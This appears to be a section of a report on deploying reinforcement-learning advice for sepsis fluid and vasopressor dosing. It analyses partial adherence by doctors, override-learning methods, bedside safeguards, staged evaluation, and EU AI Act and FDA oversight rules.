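Some researchers are adding a survey before deployment. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is a University of Pennsylvania protocol for one such survey, covering sepsis and severe lung failure, with results expected in 2026. The researchers plan to test whether AI-generated treatment recommendations can be told apart from human ones, and to ask clinicians whether the treatments seem safe and appropriate. Clinicians would be less likely to dismiss a system early if its recommendations passed as human,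 but that test would also favour systems that recommend what doctors already do, as the insulin system mostly did.

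## What is a learned policy worth if doctors follow only part of it?

The AI Clinician's policy has an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for doctors' own decisions. That estimate applies only if patients get the recommended doses in every four-hour block. In a real unit, doctors would see the recommendations and then choose the doses themselves. The value of the resulting mixture of recommended doses and doctors' own choices can be lower than that of usual care or higher than that of the policy.

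### The treatment rule that patients get

We can write the mixture as

$$\pi_{\text{given}}(a\mid s)=\sum_{r}\pi_{\text{AI}}(r\mid s)\,h(a\mid s,r)$$

In this formula, *s* is the patient's state, *r* is a treatment the system might recommend and *a* is the treatment the patient gets. $\pi_{\text{AI}}(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the system recommends *r* in state *s*, and $h(a\mid s,r)$ is the probability that a doctor who sees *r* in that state gives *a*. The AI Clinician recommends a single pair of doses in each state, so its sum has only one term. If doctors always followed the recommendation, $\pi_{\text{given}}$ would equal $\pi_{\text{AI}}$, and the estimate of 84.5 would apply to $\pi_{\text{given}}$.

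Following only part of a recommendation can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose, using invented values, that usual care is high fluid with a low vasopressor dose, which is worth 70, and the AI recommends low fluid with a high vasopressor dose, which is worth 80. A doctor who raises the vasopressor dose but keeps fluid high gives a treatment worth only 60.

| What doctors do | Share of doctors | Treatment | Value |
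|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all of the advice | 40% | Low fluid, high vasopressor | 80 |
| Take only the vasopressor advice | 35% | High fluid, high vasopressor | 60 |
| Ignore the advice | 25% | High fluid, low vasopressor | 70 |

The average is 0.40 × 80 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 70.5. This is half a point better than usual care, compared with the 10 points expected if every doctor followed the policy fully. Doctors who follow all of the advice score 10 points above usual care and those who follow half of it score 10 below, so the gain disappears if the two groups are the same size. Yet researchers studying these doctors might well call the system influential, since 75% of them raised the vasopressor as recommended.

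The loss arises because the two drugs interact. If each part of the advice did some good on its own, following half of it would give part of the benefit. But the system scores pairs of doses, so a high score for one pair is no reason to expect a good result when a doctor follows the advice on one drug and chooses a different dose of the other. Clinicians who negotiated with the retrained AI Clinician most often accepted its advice on one drug and rejected it on the other, so this kind of mixture is realistic, although the numbers in the example are made up.

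### When overrides improve the result

Now suppose doctors accept or reject each recommendation as a whole. Usual care is still worth 70, but the AI's treatment is worth 85 for four fifths of patients and 60 for the rest. Following every recommendation is again worth 80. If doctors follow 90% of the good recommendations and override 80% of the bad ones, the result is 80.4, slightly better than the AI alone and much better than usual care. They override 24% of all recommendations in this case. Overriding the same number at random would give 77.6, so the override rate is a poor guide to what the system is worth in use.

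In other fields, overriding recommendations has both helped and hurt. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profits on newer, growing products, probably because the tool had less past data on these. If intensive care follows a similar pattern, there would be a stronger case for overriding recommendations based on only a few past patients.

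The best evidence from sepsis comes from an experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians, which Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their system used data from similar past patients, not RL, to estimate the risk of death under 12 treatment plans, and ranked the plans by that risk. On past records, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the original doctors' decisions overall, but not in complex cases, which were the kind used in the experiment. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

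Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. Always following the recommendation would have achieved only 31.8%. If physicians had followed some recommendations at random and otherwise kept to their own plans, the result would have been between 31.8% and 47.1%. Unless the 56.3% was due to chance, they were selective about which recommendations they followed.

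The physicians' improvement seems to have come from choosing plans one step away from the recommended one, such as the same vasopressor level with a little more fluid. When the advice was poor, physicians chose these neighbouring plans in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI, and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Physicians did not improve by spotting which recommendations to accept. They chose the recommended plan more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), but this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

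So partial following, which ruined the result in the invented example, may have helped here. The evidence is suggestive at best, because neither the improvement over unaided physicians (p = 0.077) nor the increase in neighbouring plans after poor advice (p = 0.09) was statistically significant. "Optimal" also refers to the experts' ratings of a treatment rather than to how patients did on it. And each case involved a single decision, whereas an RL policy covers a series of them.

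### How a delay changes the patient's later states

Suppose the AI recommends little fluid and a high vasopressor dose at noon, but the doctor gives a litre of fluid and waits until four o'clock to start the vasopressor. By then, the patient may have higher blood pressure and more fluid in the lungs, a different state from the one the recommended treatment was meant to produce. The noon recommendation's Q-value depended partly on the states that would have followed it. Starting the vasopressor at four can't recover those states, because the patient has already received the fluid.

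The system will make a new recommendation at four, based on the patient's new state. That helps, but the best treatment from that point may still have a worse expected outcome than following either the AI's plan or ordinary care from the start.

It can also be harmful to follow the advice now and abandon it later. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a simple example in which the advice leads first to an unfamiliar situation and then to a good outcome. Usual practice never reaches that situation and handles it badly. If doctors follow each piece of advice with probability θ, and we use the discount factor of 0.5 from one of the paper's illustrations, the value is

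$$V(\theta)=0.5-0.95\,\theta+\theta^2$$

Usual practice (θ = 0) is worth 0.50 and full adherence (θ = 1) is worth 0.55, but the value falls to 0.38 if doctors follow 80% of the advice and to 0.275 if they follow half. The system improves on usual practice only if doctors follow more than 95% of its advice. In intensive care, partial adherence could cause this kind of loss when an evening doctor starts an unfamiliar treatment and a night doctor switches back to the usual one halfway through.

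In another version of the example, usual practice handles the unfamiliar situation better than the AI. Following half of the advice is then worth 0.775, more than following all or none of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet chose the numbers to show that both results are possible, so we can't use them to judge which is more likely in sepsis.

### Advice that allows for partial following

If developers know how often doctors will follow the advice, they can take this into account when training the system. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that doctors follow a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise do what they usually do. The value of a state is then

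$$V_\theta(s)=\theta\,\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_a \pi_{\text{usual}}(a\mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a)$$

where $\pi_{\text{usual}}(a\mid s)$ is the probability that doctors choose treatment *a* without advice. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the patient gets *a* now and doctors keep following the advice only some of the time. The system recommends the treatment with the highest $Q_\theta$. This looks like ordinary RL, but the later states have different values because they include the doctors' future overrides. A treatment that only works if everyone sticks with it loses value, and a more forgiving one may replace it.

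With an accurate model of patients and of usual practice, this method can't do worse than usual practice. Developers who know only a range for θ can plan for the lowest value in it. If θ is high enough, the ordinary policy is still the best advice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested the method on a simplified patient model with five levels of illness and three possible doses, without involving clinicians. By ignoring partial adherence, the ordinary policy lost up to 6.52% of the achievable value if usual practice was always to give a low dose, and up to 0.97% if it was always to give a medium dose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested patients' compliance rather than doctors' overrides. Its simulated diabetes patients followed 100%, 75% or 50% of a system's advice, and their glucose control was generally worse when they followed less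 of it.

The method assumes that a doctor takes a recommendation whole or not at all. This is a problem for sepsis, because the method would leave out the 35% of doctors in the first invented example who took only the vasopressor advice. To include them, developers would need to estimate the full function *h*. Suppose they did, and low fluid with a low vasopressor dose is worth 74. The system could then recommend only the reduction in fluid. If the same 40% of doctors followed that advice and the rest kept to usual care, the average would be 0.40 × 74 + 0.60 × 70 = 71.6, which is better than the 70.5 from recommending the best treatment.

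Patients whose doctors would have followed the full advice do worse under this approach, because they get a treatment worth 74 instead of 80. Doctors would also have to know that the system adjusts its advice to their expected behaviour, or they would mistake the recommended dose for the one with the best estimated outcome.

### Showing several acceptable treatments

Instead of predicting which advice doctors will accept, a system can give them a choice. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a policy that lists every treatment whose value is close to the best. It includes treatment *a* if

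$$Q(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state under the best possible policy and ζ is the margin that developers are willing to give up. With a best value of 80 and ζ = 0.05, the cut-off is 76. In this rule, *Q* assumes that at every later step the doctor picks the worst treatment on the list. Without that precaution, small losses could multiply. A doctor who gave up 5% at each of ten decisions could end up with only 60% of the original value.

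A list could prevent the harmful combination in the first invented example. With ζ = 0.15, the cut-off would be 68, so the list would include the AI's pair (80) and usual care (70) but not high doses of both (60). A doctor who wanted to accept only the vasopressor advice would see that the resulting combination was not on the list.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 sepsis patients from the Boston database, with 750 states as in the AI Clinician. On a critical-care physician's advice, they used larger fluid levels than the AI Clinician, with the top level starting at 2 litres in four hours. With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. Two methods of estimating value from past records gave 91.6 and 92.2 for the best single treatment, and 84.3 and 89.7 for choosing among the acceptable treatments. Doctors' actual decisions scored 73.1. As in all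 such comparisons, these estimates are weakened by the fact that the sickest patients got different treatment.

Some of the lists were strange because, in certain states, very high doses of both drugs counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that the outcome would have been similar either way. Or the records may contain too few such treatments to estimate their values well. An intensive-care physician on the team helped interpret the results, but no clinicians tried the system.

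The experiment with 228 physicians comes closest to a test. Some participants saw the two or three treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, and they chose an optimal treatment in 47.9% of decisions, about the same as unaided physicians. Participants who saw a single recommendation did so in 56.3% of decisions, but the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.14). One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". However, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues always showed this group at least two options, while Tang and colleagues' rule would show only one when it was clearly better than the rest.

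### Leaving the decision to the doctor

A system can also give no advice when the doctor is likely to do better alone. Deciding this separately for each moment ignores what happens next, so Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare handing over now with handing over one step later. Their system defers to the doctor if

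$$P\left(V_{\text{AI now}}(s)<V_{\text{doctor now}}(s)-c\right)>\tau$$

Both values are calculated on the assumption that the AI and the doctor will share later decisions under the same rule. The cost *c* represents the burden on the doctor, and τ is how sure the system must be that deferring is better before it defers. To estimate the probability that deferring is better, the developers generate many models of how patients respond to treatment, all consistent with the records, and calculate the share in which it is. The system can then defer before the patient's condition worsens.

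Joshi and colleagues tested a system in a diabetes simulator whose patients gradually changed. It deferred to a simulated expert at 40% of steps and scored 36.9, compared with 34.2 for the expert alone and 13.2 for the AI alone. The combination also scored highest in tests on HIV records. Clinical collaborators supplied one of the treatment rules for the HIV tests, but the "doctor" in every test was a fixed rule rather than a person reacting to the system.

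The method also assumes that the AI's treatment goes ahead whenever the system doesn't defer. But a system that only advises can only show a recommendation or show nothing. In the first invented example, showing the recommendation is better only if more doctors follow all of it than follow just the vasopressor half. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) comes closer to modeling this choice because it includes both the probability that a person follows the advice and the option to give none.

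Other researchers have tried to protect doctors' attention by withholding some advice. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) trains an antibiotic-prescribing system with a bonus for deferring to the doctor, so that it gives advice mainly where doctors are likely to make a mistake. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which people made better decisions if they got advice only when it was likely to help than if they got it every time. The experiment did not test drug dosing, where it is harder to know when advice helps.

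### Learning from overrides

All of these methods leave open what the system should learn when a doctor overrides it. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes treating each override as a statement of preference. Leaving out a term for how the hospital is paid, its model is

$$P(\text{doctor prefers }a'\text{ to }r)=\sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a')-R(s,r)]\big)$$

where *r* is the recommended treatment, *a′* is what the doctor chose and *R* is the estimated worth of a treatment. The function σ converts the difference into a probability. The weight β(κ) is larger for clinicians with more estimated skill, κ, in the relevant area. Training adjusts *R* until the overrides in the data become likely, so a treatment that skilled doctors keep choosing gains value. A modified dose is especially informative because it shows which way the recommendation was off.

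The proposal recognises that overrides have different causes and calls for a different response to each. Here are its five types with examples from sepsis:

| Type | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient had heart surgery yesterday, which the system doesn't record | Add the missing information |
| Judgement | The doctor has the same data but thinks the dose is wrong | Lower the treatment's estimated worth |
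| Workflow | The doctor agrees but is busy with another patient | Nothing; leave the case out |
| Protocol | The unit requires fluid first | Record the rule |
| Capability | The doctor isn't confident about starting the drug | Support the doctor and keep the recommendation |

Doctors don't label their overrides, so a classifier has to infer the type of each override from patterns in their decisions and any reasons they record. It could easily misclassify habit as judgement, because in both cases the doctor has the same data as the system and chooses differently.

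In the first invented example, 60% of doctors keep fluid high despite the advice. A system that learned from them could end up recommending usual care instead. Overrides would almost disappear, and doctors would probably think the system was much better. But its value would be 70, without the 10-point gain that had justified using RL.

*Learning from Disagreement* uses the term suppression bias for a version of this problem in which the system drops correct but difficult recommendations because many clinicians lack the skill to carry them out. The paper proposes giving skilled clinicians more weight. But the system estimates skill partly from how well its current model predicts a clinician's choices, so a doctor who is right where the model is wrong may be rated as less skilled. Weighting also makes things worse if experienced doctors share the same habit, a problem the paper acknowledges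 and calls amplification bias.

Such an error is hard to undo. Once the system stops recommending a treatment, doctors can't accept the recommendation, so no new data will show that it was right. The paper suggests testing suppressed recommendations on held-out cases and checking the learned values against patients' outcomes, though it notes that the outcome check needs careful causal methods. In sepsis, this check has the original problem, because doctors' reasons for overriding a dose may also affect whether the patient survives.

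Altitude, a company, developed the proposal from its work in outpatient chronic care. The paper reports no test results. It argues that chronic care suits the method because the same clinicians make similar decisions for months and can see what happens to their patients. The paper describes overrides in acute care as one-off events with little context, which suggests that even the method's supporters would expect less from it in an ICU.

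Developers can learn from overrides in sepsis even if they don't treat them as evidence of the best dose. If doctors often mention recent surgery when they override a recommendation, developers can add surgery to the patient's record and recalculate the Q-values from outcomes. This corrects the system without training it to copy doctors' habits. Overrides also provide direct evidence about *h*, the probability that doctors will give a certain treatment after seeing a certain recommendation, which developers need to estimate the policy's value in practice.

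## What should a hospital require before doctors see such recommendations?

Nobody can know how doctors will respond to a system's advice on real patients until some doctors have seen it. A hospital therefore has to choose its safeguards on incomplete evidence, then gather better evidence in stages, starting with tests that cannot harm patients.

In this table, "tested" means that researchers compared clinicians who had the safeguard with clinicians who didn't. "Inferred" means that the safeguard responds to something researchers have observed, and "proposed" means that it rests on argument alone.

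| Safeguard | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A senior colleague within reach | Inferred | Juniors in the mock ward often asked for help, but no senior came |
| Doctor's own dose before the advice | Inferred | Every doctor in the mock ward worked this way, so there was no comparison |
| Several treatments instead of one | Tested, no clear difference | 228 physicians, using a system without RL |
| A range of doses | Proposed | The sepsis experiments showed exact doses or lists of treatments |
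| Fixed limits outside the policy | Inferred | Penalties during training removed few hazardous recommendations |
| Displayed uncertainty | Proposed for doses | Reliability ratings helped physicians making diagnoses |
| Training for the whole team | Inferred | A scripted nurse talked two doctors into accepting unsafe doses |

### Who uses the system, and for which patients

Imperial College London accepted only senior registrars, ICU fellows and consultants as reviewers for the shadow-mode study of the AI Clinician. A hospital could copy that rule for live use, but seniors in the mock ward also let unsafe doses through. They asked for a second opinion less than half as often as juniors asked for help. The rule would also exclude many of the doctors at the bedside at night.

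It seems better to let any ICU doctor use the system as long as a named senior can answer calls for help within minutes. Until the senior answers, the patient's existing treatment continues. Juniors in the mock ward asked for help in 70% of cases. At that rate, a unit with ten sepsis patients, each getting a recommendation every four hours, would have 42 calls a day. At five minutes each, they would take three and a half hours of a senior's time. Most of these calls would not add work, because the doctors asked for help about as often before they saw any advice.

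A unit without a senior doctor at night could switch the system off until morning. But a treatment that an evening doctor starts on the system's advice may work only if the night doctor continues it, so the unit would need a plan for patients partway through treatment.

Imperial's study also excludes patients who are not meant to receive full active care, patients whom doctors don't expect to live another 24 hours, and planned surgical admissions. Similar exclusions might have helped both patients whose records Ji and colleagues examined. The man with the lung tumour would have stopped getting recommendations once he decided against aggressive treatment. The woman recovering from a heart bypass would never have had any recommendations if her operation was planned. But patients who develop sepsis after planned surgery get no advice, and staff have to keep the exclusions up to date by hand.

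### The doctor's own dose comes first

The hospital should require doctors to enter the fluid and vasopressor rates they would give before the system shows them anything. This might take 20 seconds per recommendation, or 20 minutes a day for 60 recommendations. Doctors can then compare their own dose with the system's, and the hospital can calculate how much the advice changed it. In the mock ward, Festor and colleagues had doctors rate their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after the advice. A hospital that did the same could check whether the system mainly influences doctors who are unsure.

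A doctor who enters a dose before seeing the recommendation may feel committed to that dose and reject better advice. Busy doctors may also just copy the pump's current rate. If nearly every first dose equals the current rate, the entry has probably become a formality, and a weight of advice calculated from it is a poor measure of the recommendation's influence. Doctors also need a way to skip this step in an emergency.

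### Ranges and lists

A single recommended dose, such as 0.13 mcg/kg/min, looks more precise than the evidence supports. A range shows the uncertainty better, but separate ranges for two drugs can mislead. If the acceptable treatments are low fluid with a high vasopressor dose and high fluid with a low one, separate ranges would also seem to allow high doses of both. Listing the acceptable combinations avoids this problem.

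Showing a range or list of options can also reduce the system's benefit, because doctors have little reason to change their plan if it is among them. In the experiment with 228 physicians, those who saw several treatments did no better than those who saw one, so a hospital shouldn't assume that more choice leads to better decisions.

### Limits outside the learned policy

In 2022, Festor and colleagues penalised hazardous decisions during training, but the number of hazardous recommendations fell by only about 6%. A penalty makes the policy less likely to recommend a hazardous dose but doesn't prevent it from doing so. A separate rule that checks each dose before doctors see it would catch every recommendation that meets the rule's definition of a hazard.

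A safety rule can block an unsafe action or correct it. Correction seems risky for dose advice. Suppose the policy recommends 1.2 mcg/kg/min and the limit is 0.65. A corrected display would show 0.65, and the doctor would not know that the policy had produced nearly twice as much. If the system withholds the dose and states the limit, the doctor knows that something has gone wrong for this patient.

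A hospital should require limits on recommended doses that cover too little treatment as well as too much. Of the 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors that Festor and colleagues counted in the Boston records, 15,630 left a patient with very low blood pressure on no vasopressor and little or no fluid.

Any limit will sometimes block an unusual dose that would have helped. The training penalties give only a rough idea of how much benefit is lost. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, but some of that drop occurred because the new score also subtracts points for hazardous decisions. The limits should apply only to the system's advice, so that doctors can still prescribe outside them when a patient needs unusual treatment.

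### Showing how little is known

A useful display of uncertainty would give the number of similar past patients who got the treatment, a range for their survival, and any missing measurements. For the bypass patient, the display would have looked something like this:

| Treatment | Similar past patients | Survived | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor (recommended) | 6 | 6 | 54% to 100% |
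| About 30 ml of fluid, no vasopressor | 161 | 148 | 87% to 95% |

Showing an uncertainty interval with each recommendation lets a doctor see at once when almost no data support it. But these intervals account only for small samples, not for bias in the records, so a narrow interval can give false reassurance. The display also puts new treatments at a disadvantage, because a treatment that doctors have rarely tried will always have a wide interval, even if it is better. Reading the intervals also adds time to every decision.

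### Training everyone at the bedside

Nurses need to know what the AI Clinician leaves out, such as recent operations, and that they can challenge a dose. They adjust the vasopressor, and in interviews by Micocci and colleagues they raised specific objections to the system's doses. Doctors also need practice in standing by a decision when a colleague disagrees, because two junior doctors in the mock ward gave way to a nurse who argued for the AI.

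Teaching people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice after a 20-hour course on AI. Practicing on cases with planted errors seems more promising, though it is only a proposal. Training 100 staff for two hours each would take 200 working hours, and the hospital would have to repeat it as staff change.

### Why a doctor's approval is not a safety case

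A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It should not rest only on the fact that a doctor approves every dose. Festor and colleagues (2022) used a safety-engineering method called AMLAS, which links each hazard to a software requirement. A hospital could do the same for the whole ward by recording who or what would catch each hazard.

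The fixed limit and the doctor would both be checks against an extreme overdose. Only the doctor could catch a dose that looks ordinary but is wrong because the patient had surgery the day before. If a laboratory result belongs to another patient, the doctor and the system may both use the same wrong number, so the doctor's approval adds very little protection.

A hospital can also overestimate how well two checks work together if it assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a fixed limit misses 10% of unsafe doses and doctors miss 17%. If the failures were independent, 1.7% of unsafe doses would get past both. But the doses that get past the limit are the less extreme ones, which doctors find harder to recognise. If doctors miss 60% of those, 6% of unsafe doses get past both checks, more than three times as many.

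### Four stages of evaluation

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a circular problem. Hospitals may want some evidence that a system works before they test it on patients, but early research rarely provides it. A hospital can get around this by evaluating the system in stages and increasing patients' exposure to it only after it passes each stage.

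The order of the stages below follows from the studies so far, but the stopping rules are proposals. The hospital should set its own rules before each stage begins and give people other than the developers the authority to apply them.

| Stage | What to record | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden running on live data | Advice, dose the patient got, missing data, outcome | Reviewers judge more than 1% of the advice unsafe, or a dose outside the limits gets through |
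| Simulation with planted errors | First dose, advice, final dose, reason for override, request for help | Planted errors make doctors' final doses unsafe clearly more often than their first doses |
| Supervised use | All of the above, plus the dose the pump gave and the outcome | Serious harm that reviewers trace to the advice, or more hazardous prescriptions than during hidden running |
| Trial with and without the system | The same in both groups, leaving out the advice where there is none, plus deaths and complications | More deaths or serious complications with the system, by a margin set in advance |

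The hospital should run the system hidden from doctors for long enough to find rare errors. If reviewers find no unsafe dose among *n* independent recommendations, the true rate of unsafe doses could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 450 recommendations, from 15 patients over five days each, that rate is 0.7%. The uncertainty is larger in practice because recommendations for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. Finding no unsafe doses in so few patients wouldn't justify skipping the simulation.

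The simulation should include moderate overdoses and doses that are wrong only because of something in the patient's notes, as well as extreme ones. If doctors catch 90 of 100 planted errors of one kind, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 95%, so a hospital needs about 100 errors of each kind. With two planted errors per doctor, it would need 50 doctors for each kind. That is expensive, so several hospitals may have to share the work.

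In supervised use, the doctors on duty see the advice for a small number of patients, and a senior reviews each decision soon afterwards. Imperial College London's planned XP2 study would be an example. Because the study is observational, it can show what doctors do with the advice but not whether it helps patients. After three months, a hospital could bring the same doctors back to the mock ward to see whether they catch as many errors as before. This test needs a mock ward because a hospital can't plant dangerous doses in real patients' records.

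DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), sets out what researchers should report from early studies of AI decision support in live use. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should describe who used the system and on which patients, how often users departed from the advice and why, and when users changed their minds because of it. They should also report errors, changes to the software during the study, and how users' performance changed with practice. Software changes matter for an RL system because a retrained policy may give different advice for the same patient. After retraining, the policy should again run without doctors seeing its advice.

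DECIDE-AI doesn't set a standard that a system must meet, so a study can follow every item and still describe a dangerous system. The hospital therefore needs its own stopping rules.

The trial is necessary even if every earlier stage goes well. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in real use. The trial should compare doctors who have the system with doctors who don't.

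It would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. For a fall from 30% to 27%, that is about 3,500 per group. A doctor who sees the advice for one patient may treat the next patient differently, so researchers should randomise whole units instead of single patients. Patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, which increases the number needed. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, it roughly triples, to about 21,000 patients in total. No single hospital could run such a trial. Researchers could use a short-term measure such as blood pressure to make it smaller, but treatments that improve such numbers have sometimes led to worse survival.

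### Why a high acceptance rate is a poor target

A higher acceptance rate can mean that doctors follow more unsafe recommendations, though managers may be tempted to use it as the measure of success because it is easy to count. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Doctors in a unit that accepts 95% of all recommendations, safe or unsafe, would follow 19 of those 20, while doctors in a unit that accepts 75% of the safe recommendations and 20% of the unsafe ones would follow 4.

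| | Overall acceptance | Unsafe doses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| Second unit | 74% | 4 of 20 |

A hospital should set targets for unsafe final doses and patients' outcomes rather than for acceptance, and use the reasons for overrides to find faults. If it aimed for high acceptance, it would treat the first unit as the example to follow, and developers could raise the rate by recommending whatever doctors already do. A very low acceptance rate is still worth investigating, because doctors who reject nearly everything get little from the advice.

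### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that rule, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
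- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The right to override is easy to provide, and doctors in the experiments used it often. Protecting doctors from automation bias by making them aware of it is harder, as the trained physicians in Pakistan showed. A stop button on a dosing system hides the advice but doesn't change a drug already running at the advised dose, so the hospital also needs a procedure for reviewing those doses.

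*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For sepsis, the hospital controls much of the context, including workload and whether a senior clinician is available at night. Article 26 of the Act does require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

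The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Annex I includes the law on medical devices, so the later date would normally apply to a system that recommends doses for treating sepsis.

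Two other changes could weaken the protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements, possibly including Article 14, because a product law already gives equal or better protection. A system lawfully on the market before the 2028 date only has to comply once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. Those systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys a system in early 2028 therefore can't assume that it meets Article 14, and should write the oversight requirements into the contract.

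The European Union also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital might satisfy the law with a two-hour briefing, without showing that its staff can recognise a bad dose.

### Independent review in American guidance

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the latest guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps the same legal framework as earlier versions. The current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not legally binding. Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

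1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific treatment directive.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The AI Clinician would probably fail several of the FDA's criteria. It recommends one exact dose of each drug, which looks like a directive. It uses repeated measurements of vital signs, and the FDA counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern in one of its examples. Offering a list of treatments would help with the third criterion but not the fourth. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review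 the basis of the advice.

The urgency of the decision could therefore change whether software counts as a device. The FDA gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt. Software that advises on vasopressors for a patient with falling blood pressure is much more like the sepsis alarm.

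An analysis in National Law Review noted that the FDA's guidance had dropped most of its language about time-critical decisions under the third criterion but still mentioned them there at least once, perhaps by oversight. The FDA clarified its position in its 29 January version by deleting the leftover reference from its discussion of that criterion. Time pressure now matters mainly under the fourth criterion, together with how automated the software is.

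The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has less time to consider other information. It cites one source, a 2004 conference paper. The precaution is still reasonable, although the sepsis experiments can't confirm the FDA's reasoning because the doctors in the mock ward were under no time pressure.

To let doctors review a recommendation independently, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's inputs, its method, the data used to develop it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. If a hospital required all of this from the AI Clinician's developers, a doctor could learn that the data came from Boston patients treated between 2001 and 2012. But the doctor still couldn't work out at the bedside why one dose has a higher Q-value than another. They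 could check how many similar patients had received the recommended dose and what information was missing, which is enough to reject some bad advice but not to confirm that the dose is right.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is generally a medical device and comes under FDA oversight. The guidance doesn't cover what the FDA would then require, so a hospital can't treat the four criteria as safety tests that an approved dosing system has passed.
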